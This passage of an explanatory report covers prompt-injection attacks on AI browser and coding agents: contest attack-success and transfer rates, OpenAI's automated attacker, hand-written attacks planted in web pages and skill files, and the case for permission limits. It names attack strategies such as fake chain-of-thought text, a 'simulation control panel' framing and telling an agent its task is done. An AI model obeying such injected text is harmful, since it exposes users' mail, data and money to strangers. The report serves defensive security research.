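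Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but with those roughly 60 successes contestants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, or 35%. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace as contestants made more attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were also among the more resistant models. GPT-5 took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues' figures imply that it did so without being noticed in roughly 1%. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave and received fewer attempts than the others, so people had less practice attacking the model on which OpenAI later compared them with GPT-Red. A low rate in the contest didn't mean a model could withstand stronger attacks. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% on a separate Gray Swan benchmark for a group of models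 that included GPT-5.1.

The contest had several features that affect how far its rates apply to real products:

- Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a stranger sending an email would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treated the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.
- They had only one chance to influence each conversation, while a real attacker could send several messages.
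- The organisers switched off the companies' filters and, for most models, extended reasoning. The Atlas agent had both.
- The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly measure a few dozen skilled people.

Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. Contestants saw the models only under random aliases and could not single out or spare a particular company, which reduces the concern about bias. The paper's authors also included OpenAI employees.

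After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

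An attacker who can beat a resistant model therefore has a good chance against weaker ones, but practice on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one. This strengthens OpenAI's case for training its attacker against its own best models, as well as the case for withholding the texts of successful attacks. However, the 44 attacks are a small sample, and contestants could adapt a trick that worked on one model for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

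Contestants also used some of the ideas that OpenAI's attacker found. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the most successful, the fake chain-of-thought attack, worked in 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts. OpenAI's machine-written version succeeded much more often against GPT-5.1, which suggests that careful optimisation can matter more than the idea, though OpenAI tested direct injection and the contest figure covers all the models. A single contestant wrote another family of attacks, 63 nearly identical texts telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

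CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that CAISI helped with the analysis methods and would receive the contest data to improve its own tests. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models. OpenAI could therefore have trained on some of the contest attacks, which is another reason for caution about GPT-5.6's perfect resistance to them when they were replayed.

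### What later attacks on OpenAI's models found

Gray Swan ran more contests in 2026, and other developers now use its tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, includes Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bug bounty among the outside evaluations of the company's first open model. Regular contests with new attacks keep such tests current.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an indirect prompt injection benchmark, which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. That chance was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any company other than Anthropic.

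Training against GPT-Red therefore seems to have made almost no difference on this benchmark, whereas OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red as the attacker showed a steady fall in attack success from GPT-5.3 onwards. The two results are compatible if GPT-5.6 mainly learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. GPT-5.5 had also trained against GPT-Red's precursors, so most of the benefit may have come earlier. Anthropic is a competitor and may not have used the best settings for OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from an evaluation with Gray Swan, was higher, at 27.0% within 15 attempts, so Anthropic does not appear to have made the model look unusually weak.

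### Hand-written attacks in a test browser

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether attacks described in published papers still work when a person writes them by hand. Saban wrote 56 attack texts and planted them in eight purpose-built websites, including an HR portal, a bank and an email service. In 564 of the 793 runs, two older models did short reading tasks, and the attacks worked 6% to 7% of the time, almost always by telling the agent that its task was already finished.

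On longer tasks with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the attacks failed in all 140 runs. This count excludes 18 runs on a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. In two of the excluded runs, the agent stopped early, as the attacker wanted. If the 140 runs were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. According to Saban's breakdown, only 58 of the runs used GPT-5.4, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% for that model alone. GPT-5.4 also ran out of steps in all ten attempts at one email task, so the failed attacks there are weaker evidence of resistance than they would be if the agent could complete the task.

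Saban also varied the agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even when told to follow any notices on the page, which suggests that the resistance came from the model's weights. OpenAI had also attributed the Atlas checkpoint's resistance to its weights, but Saban did not repeat this test with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's attacker doesn't explain the overall result either, since Anthropic's model resisted the attacks just as well.

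Saban then tried an automated attacker, a baseline from the AutoInject project. It added a string of random word fragments to a hand-written attack, ran the agent, and was supposed to keep whichever string earned the best reward. For each model, it had five tries at each of ten combinations of task and attack. The experiment cost about $10. All 100 runs failed, so the attacker had no successes to learn from and was in effect guessing.

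The experiment did not include RL-Hammer, any attacker with a much larger budget, or AutoInject's trained model, which Chen and colleagues had allowed up to 260 tries per scenario. Saban therefore declined to conclude that attackers trained with reinforcement learning would fail, and expected them to do far better than the hand-written texts. Saban also warned against citing the benchmark as evidence that browser agents are safe in use.

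Saban's explanation for the zero is less certain. Earlier papers reported success rates of 42% to 98%, and Saban attributed the gap mainly to the unusual wording that reinforcement learning finds. But those papers also attacked older models, and models have since improved a lot. Anthropic reported that the success rate of attacks on its browser agent fell from 49.36% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. Four of the six papers Saban checked had attacked models that were no longer available and had not released their attack texts, so nobody can repeat those experiments to separate the two explanations.

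A smaller test in the same paper, using pages from another benchmark, had less reassuring results. The two newer models took a step towards the attacker's goal in one of 30 runs with hostile pop-ups. They did so in five of 20 runs when the hostile text was in an email or chat message. Most of these runs went no further than a login page, but email posed the greatest risk to Atlas users.

Saban also tested the two models as coding agents. In those tests, the attacks were in skill files, instruction documents that a coding agent loads before it starts work.

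| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, in web pages | 0 of 82 | 0 of 58 |
| Automated with random endings, in web pages | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Hand-written, in skill files (best method) | 40 of 40 | 79 of 100 |
| Hand-written, in skill files (all methods) | 40 of 120 | 227 of 340 |

Saban concluded that companies had hardened their models mainly for the browser, where researchers had tested them most. The comparison is not quite fair, because a coding agent is supposed to follow its skill files but has no reason to obey an advertisement. OpenAI excluded such files when it defined what GPT-Red could alter. Still, a user may install a stranger's skill file in good faith, and the results suggest that a model that resists hostile web pages may not resist hostile text elsewhere.

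### Atlas's closure

OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice of the browser's planned shutdown on August 9, 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) explained that the company had split Atlas's functions between two products. One is a redesigned ChatGPT desktop app that includes a browser, Codex and a general office agent called ChatGPT Work. The other is a Chrome extension that answers questions about the page the user is viewing and can start longer tasks. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, also browse from the cloud.

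Testing these successors would not show how well the December update worked, because they run on later models and have different capabilities. For example, OpenAI lists downloads among the features of the new app's browser, while the Atlas agent could not download files. The app also combines browsing with coding, and Saban's results suggest that a model's resistance to attacks may differ greatly between the two.

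A proper comparison of the old and new checkpoints had become mostly impossible long before Atlas shut down, because users could not choose their checkpoint and OpenAI moved them all to the new one in December. Someone who had recorded how often a set of attacks worked in November 2025 could have repeated the test in January, but not after Atlas stopped working. Saban had the same problem when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which several earlier papers had attacked, before Saban could test it.

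Only OpenAI can now make the comparison possible. If it kept both checkpoints, it could test them on the screenshot scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, or give CAISI or UK AISI temporary access to run the test. That would measure the change in the model using attacks written outside OpenAI. To measure the effect of the stronger safeguards shipped in the same update, testers would also need a working copy of Atlas as it was in December 2025.

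## How researchers and security officials judged the approach

Outside researchers who commented on OpenAI's automated attacker generally thought it useful, but they doubted it could make a browser agent safe enough to trust with someone's mailbox. Some wanted firmer limits on what such an agent may do.

Several of these commentators work for companies that sell security products, including Rami McCarthy at Wiz and Charlie Eriksen at Aikido Security. Such companies gain when customers believe that an AI developer's own defences are not enough. *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, from the security vendor Zenity Labs, still called OpenAI's work "meaningful progress" and its loop the right direction. OpenAI was judging its own work and has the opposite interest. Praise from Zenity and admissions from OpenAI are therefore more credible.

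The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have no product to sell, but neither assessed the Atlas attacker. David C wrote the NCSC's advice two weeks before OpenAI announced the attacker, and Jessica Ji of CSET commented on GPT-Red.

### Whether OpenAI can stay ahead of attackers

In December, OpenAI hoped to stay ahead of outsiders through its computing power, its knowledge of its own defences and its inside access to its models, including the agent's reasoning traces. It called making full use of these advantages a "long-term vision".

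In general advice to developers, David C mentioned another advantage defenders have. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack against the real system, and their failures leave records, such as failed tool calls. A developer who logs these may notice an attack before it works. An outsider who practises on the live product may therefore attract attention and lose the account, a risk OpenAI's attacker avoids because it can fail thousands of times in a simulator.

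Zenity Labs pointed out that an attacker needs only one success. Outsiders therefore need to find only one weakness that OpenAI missed, even if OpenAI finds more weaknesses than they do.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent has 50 separate weaknesses, and OpenAI finds and repairs each one with a probability of 95%. Suppose also that a given outsider has a 2% chance of finding any particular weakness. If all these chances are independent, the probability that somebody finds a weakness OpenAI missed is

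P = 1 − (1 − m × f)⁵⁰

m is the chance that OpenAI misses a given weakness, and f is the chance that at least one outsider finds it. With one outsider, OpenAI's repairs cut P from 64% to about 5%. With 100 outsiders working separately, f rises to 87%, and P is 89% even after the repairs. Nearly every individual attacker now fails, but at least one of the 100 will probably get through.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If outsiders search much as OpenAI's attacker does, they will also struggle to find the weaknesses it missed, and 89% is too high. If they search differently, 89% may be too low.

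Timing also helps outsiders, because a checkpoint's weights stay the same from its release until the next update, and anyone with an account can study how it behaves. But OpenAI could replace the checkpoint for every Atlas user at once, whereas flaws in ordinary software can survive for years on computers whose owners never update. This advantage depends on how quickly OpenAI notices a new attack and retrains the agent. OpenAI called its response loop rapid but did not say how long a cycle took.

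OpenAI's researchers have also argued that outsiders could not easily build an equivalent of GPT-Red. The Next Web quoted Chris Choquette-Choo calling the training of such an attacker "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". According to a copy of an MIT Technology Review article on the site fast-feed, OpenAI was confident that GPT-Red was stronger than any imitation, and its researchers had worked on it for more than a year. This is plausible, since few organisations can afford a training run of that size. But Chen and colleagues' tiny attacker broke much larger commercial models, and an outsider's attacker far weaker than GPT-Red can still find something that GPT-Red missed.

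OpenAI's own attacks also show that weaknesses remain. The Next Web reported that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model, and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but if the true figure is near 23%, someone who obtained those attacks could still expect roughly one in five to work. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep GPT-Red private. However, this prevents outside researchers from checking its results or using it to test other companies' agents.

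### Whether the attacker looks in enough places

Zenity Labs wrote that OpenAI's methods are a real help but "only cover what has already been seen". It believes that new wordings, new kinds of task and new multi-step attacks will always fall outside the training loop. Eriksen was more dismissive, saying in a December 2025 interview with Nolan that such methods "can catch obvious failures" but "don't change the underlying dynamic".

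Eriksen's description was reasonable when OpenAI had published only one demonstration, but GPT-Red later succeeded in far more of the contest scenarios than skilled people had, which contradicts the word "obvious". Zenity's claim is also too strong if it means that training helps only against attacks the model has already seen, because GPT-5.6 resisted at least half of the attacks in OpenAI's held-out tests. A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Gray Swan's 2026 contests suggest that training carries over more fully to attacks by the same attacker than to attacks by other people.

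OpenAI's researchers agree with part of the criticism. In *GPT-Red*, they argue that a model trained on a limited collection of attacks can quickly learn those attacks' patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The disagreement is over whether a trained attacker produces attacks varied enough to avoid the same problem.

OpenAI responds that training against several improving defenders forces the attacker to keep finding new tricks. It says this produces one attacker that can write many kinds of attack, and that the company can train heavily against it without building a separate specialist for each kind.

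The approach is weak in assuming that an attacker forced to change will change enough. The attacker may only move between versions of a few familiar strategies, as He and colleagues found with two smaller attackers, which kept producing successful injections after they had stopped producing new strategies. The GPT-Red researchers reported strong variety even among attacks on the same task, but they judged this by reading the attacks and did not measure it.

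Zenity also argued that as an agent becomes more capable, the ways of influencing it grow faster than its abilities. OpenAI's researchers agree at least that the problem gets harder. Nikhil Kandpal, who helped create GPT-Red, said that as models gain autonomy "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows", according to SiliconANGLE. Because OpenAI builds GPT-Red's practice tasks from its models' ordinary training tasks, the attacker's training broadens as the models gain skills. This is a sensible way to keep up, but it covers only the tasks and entry points that OpenAI has included. The clipboard attack on Atlas in October 2025, for example, only required the agent to click a button.

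Ji's reaction to GPT-Red was the most favourable from anyone outside OpenAI. SiliconANGLE, quoting MIT Technology Review, reported that Ji found the results "very promising" but thought human expertise remained critical. In the copy on fast-feed, Ji added that it would be useful to know "where human testing is most needed". The remarks appeared on July 15, 2026, the day OpenAI introduced GPT-Red and before it published the full paper, so Ji was judging early results.

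Automated red-teaming clearly does not cover everything, and Ji asks a more practical question. OpenAI has answered part of it by naming areas where GPT-Red had less training, such as images and attacks over several turns of conversation, but gaps that nobody has noticed are harder to find.

One way to estimate how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered would be to compare two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose people found 40 kinds of successful attack on an agent, a machine found 60, and 30 kinds appeared on both lists. The machine found 75% of the kinds that people found, which suggests that its 60 kinds are about 75% of the total, or 80 in all. The two lists together contain 70, so about ten kinds would remain unknown. If people and machines tend to miss the same difficult attacks, the true number would be higher. OpenAI said in December that its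 attacker had found strategies its human campaign had not, but nobody outside the company can make this estimate without knowing the size of the overlap.

In the *GPT-Red* post, OpenAI said it would continue to use the attacker alongside human and third-party red-teaming, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. The copy on fast-feed reported that the company sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it generate all the variations. A person can notice a new kind of weakness, and a machine can then write the thousands of attacks exploiting it that adversarial training needs.

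### Resistance without a guarantee

Even very broad training would leave a model that resists attacks only most of the time. David C explained why using the idea of a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix this kind of flaw in ordinary software, but David C called language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and text to read. The NCSC post lists training a model to prioritize instructions over data as one way to try to impose this distinction. OpenAI's adversarial training is a method of this kind.

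George Chalhoub of University College London similarly said in Nolan's article that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". The quotation apparently came from an earlier interview that did not concern the attacker. Eriksen called the technology "probabilistic, opaque, and easy to steer in subtle ways", and noted that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted by default. An ordinary browser normally stops a page on one site from reading the user's mail on another, but an agent that reads the page and can open the mailbox connects the two.

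Almost everyone agreed on this point, including OpenAI, which had conceded in December that guarantees were hard to provide. VentureBeat thought the news was OpenAI's admission, since people running AI systems already knew about the risk. The agreement is a little less impressive than the number of commentators would suggest, because they drew on one another. David C, for instance, thanked the security researcher Johann Rehberger for discussions and borrowed a design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, an X user.

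Under that rule, a model's privileges drop to the level of any party whose information it processes. An Atlas agent that had read a stranger's email could then have done only what the stranger could do, so it could not have sent the resignation letter. But the user wanted the agent to handle mail, and a browser agent reads text from strangers at almost every step. If applied strictly, the rule would have left the Atlas agent with hardly any privileges after its first web page. A developer could soften it by letting the agent prepare a message and requiring the user to press Send, though this would be less convenient.

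Tech Digest reported that McCarthy thought reinforcement learning could help a company adapt to changing threats, but said that agentic browsers combine moderate autonomy with very high access. Access to email and payments makes these browsers useful but also makes a successful attack more damaging, and training does not reduce that access.

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of protection. The expected loss from a campaign of attacks is

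L = n × p × d

n is the number of hostile messages that agents read, p is the share that succeed, and d is the damage from each success. Adversarial training lowers p, while limits on the agent's permissions lower d. The table uses OpenAI's rates for indirect injection, along with two invented figures. Without a limit, each successful attack steals $5,000. With a limit on what the agent can transfer without separate approval, it steals $50.

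| Share of attacks that succeed | Successes in 1,000 messages | Loss without a limit | Loss with a $50 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | About 38 | $188,500 | $1,885 |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | About 2 | $10,500 | $105 |
| 100% (a new attack that always works) | 1,000 | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |

The better model cuts the loss about 18-fold, and the limit cuts it 100-fold. More importantly, the limit still works in the last row, where the training has failed completely. This is why David C advised developers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards (ordinary software rules that constrain what a system can do) than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

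Limits work only when a developer can state the harm as a rule. A cap on payments is easy to write, but no simple rule separates an unwanted resignation letter from a wanted one, because both are emails to the user's chief executive. For harms of this kind, the agent's judgement and the user's approval are the main protections, so lowering p through training matters most.

Zenity criticized OpenAI most strongly for leaving much of the work of limiting risk to users. OpenAI advised them to use logged-out mode where possible, check confirmation requests and give narrow instructions. Zenity agreed that each measure reduces risk, but expected few people to follow the advice. Many of the most useful tasks, such as managing email or working in a company's internal systems, require the user to log in. People who see many confirmation requests also stop reading them, which Zenity said it had seen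 among users of the coding tool Cursor.

Zenity suggested giving the agent narrow instructions, such as to read emails only from a named sender, summarise them, and not reply, click links or do anything else. Most people will not write such detailed instructions each time they want help with their inbox. Zenity's account of users' habits is anecdotal, and the company benefits if businesses decide they need outside controls. But OpenAI later accepted the point about fatigue, writing in a post that frequent warnings can train people to click through them.

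### OpenAI's own case for limiting the damage

In March 2026, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu of OpenAI made an argument close to David C's. They compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and some of the lies will succeed. A sensible employer therefore trains its staff and also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. They concluded that developers should design agents so that manipulation has a limited effect "even if some attacks succeed".

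Their method assumes that an attack needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A developer who cannot make every source safe can still control the sinks.

OpenAI's link check, Safe Url, is meant to stop an agent from leaking private details through a web address. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses, with no access to users' conversations. Before an agent loads an address automatically, Safe Url looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If a hostile email tells the agent to open an address ending in the user's private details, the crawler's records almost certainly won't include it. The agent then has to try another site, or the user gets a warning. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted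 sites because a trusted site can redirect the agent to a hostile one and a strict list would produce too many false alarms.

The check does not rely on the language model's judgement, so an attacker cannot get past it by persuading the agent. But it protects against only one kind of harm. OpenAI noted that the check does not establish whether a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A hostile page at a public address loads normally, and the agent reads it.

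Rehberger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023 and later found ways around its first fixes. He reviewed the new version on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, calling it a significant improvement but "not a silver bullet". Small amounts of information could still leak, and OpenAI did not claim that the check would stop injection itself. He also worried that OpenAI's developers might not apply it everywhere, since the company had earlier left its macOS and iOS apps without the protection.

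The March post qualifies the December account mainly by changing the emphasis. In December, OpenAI said it wanted an agent that users could trust like a competent, security-aware colleague, and it focused mostly on making the model harder to fool. Shadwell and Spânu started from the example of a worker who will eventually be fooled. They also wrote that defences against manipulation cannot rely only on filtering inputs, which is consistent with the NCSC's advice and with Eriksen's call for clearer boundaries on what agents may do.

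The two approaches complement each other, and OpenAI was pursuing both before its December 2025 post, which also mentioned safeguards outside the model. Rehberger dated the first version of the link check to December 2023 and the stronger one to around August 2025, two months before Atlas launched. Shadwell and Spânu wrote that most of the attacks they knew of failed because safety training led the agent to refuse. The link check dealt with the rest. They gave no figures, and the attacks they knew of would not include unnoticed ones.

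The March post covered more briefly the harmful actions that send no data to a stranger. Shadwell and Spânu recommended that developers apply the controls they would place on a human worker in the same position. A new assistant with access to an employer's email, for example, might have to write drafts for approval. OpenAI's confirmation requests are a version of this control, although in Atlas they appear to have depended partly on the model's own judgement.

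### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

In December 2025, Eriksen thought it "reasonable to be skeptical" that browser agents were worth the risk for everyday users. David C told developers more generally that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. David C feared a repeat of SQL injection, when developers built databases into websites long before they learned to protect them, and about a decade of breaches followed.

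Under this test, the answer depends on the task. Little is at risk when an agent compares prices on public pages without logging in, and OpenAI's training may be more than enough protection. An agent with access to a company's mailbox and payment system needs limits that still work when the training fails. Eriksen and David C did not claim to know how often attacks would succeed, and OpenAI had not published a success rate for Atlas that could inform the decision.

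OpenAI's newer always-on agents, dots, don't wait for a request, whereas the Atlas agent entered a mailbox when the user asked it to. In McCarthy's terms, dots have more autonomy and at least as much access. OpenAI's tests suggest that each hostile message is much less likely to succeed than with earlier models, but an agent that reads every message as it arrives will also encounter more hostile messages.
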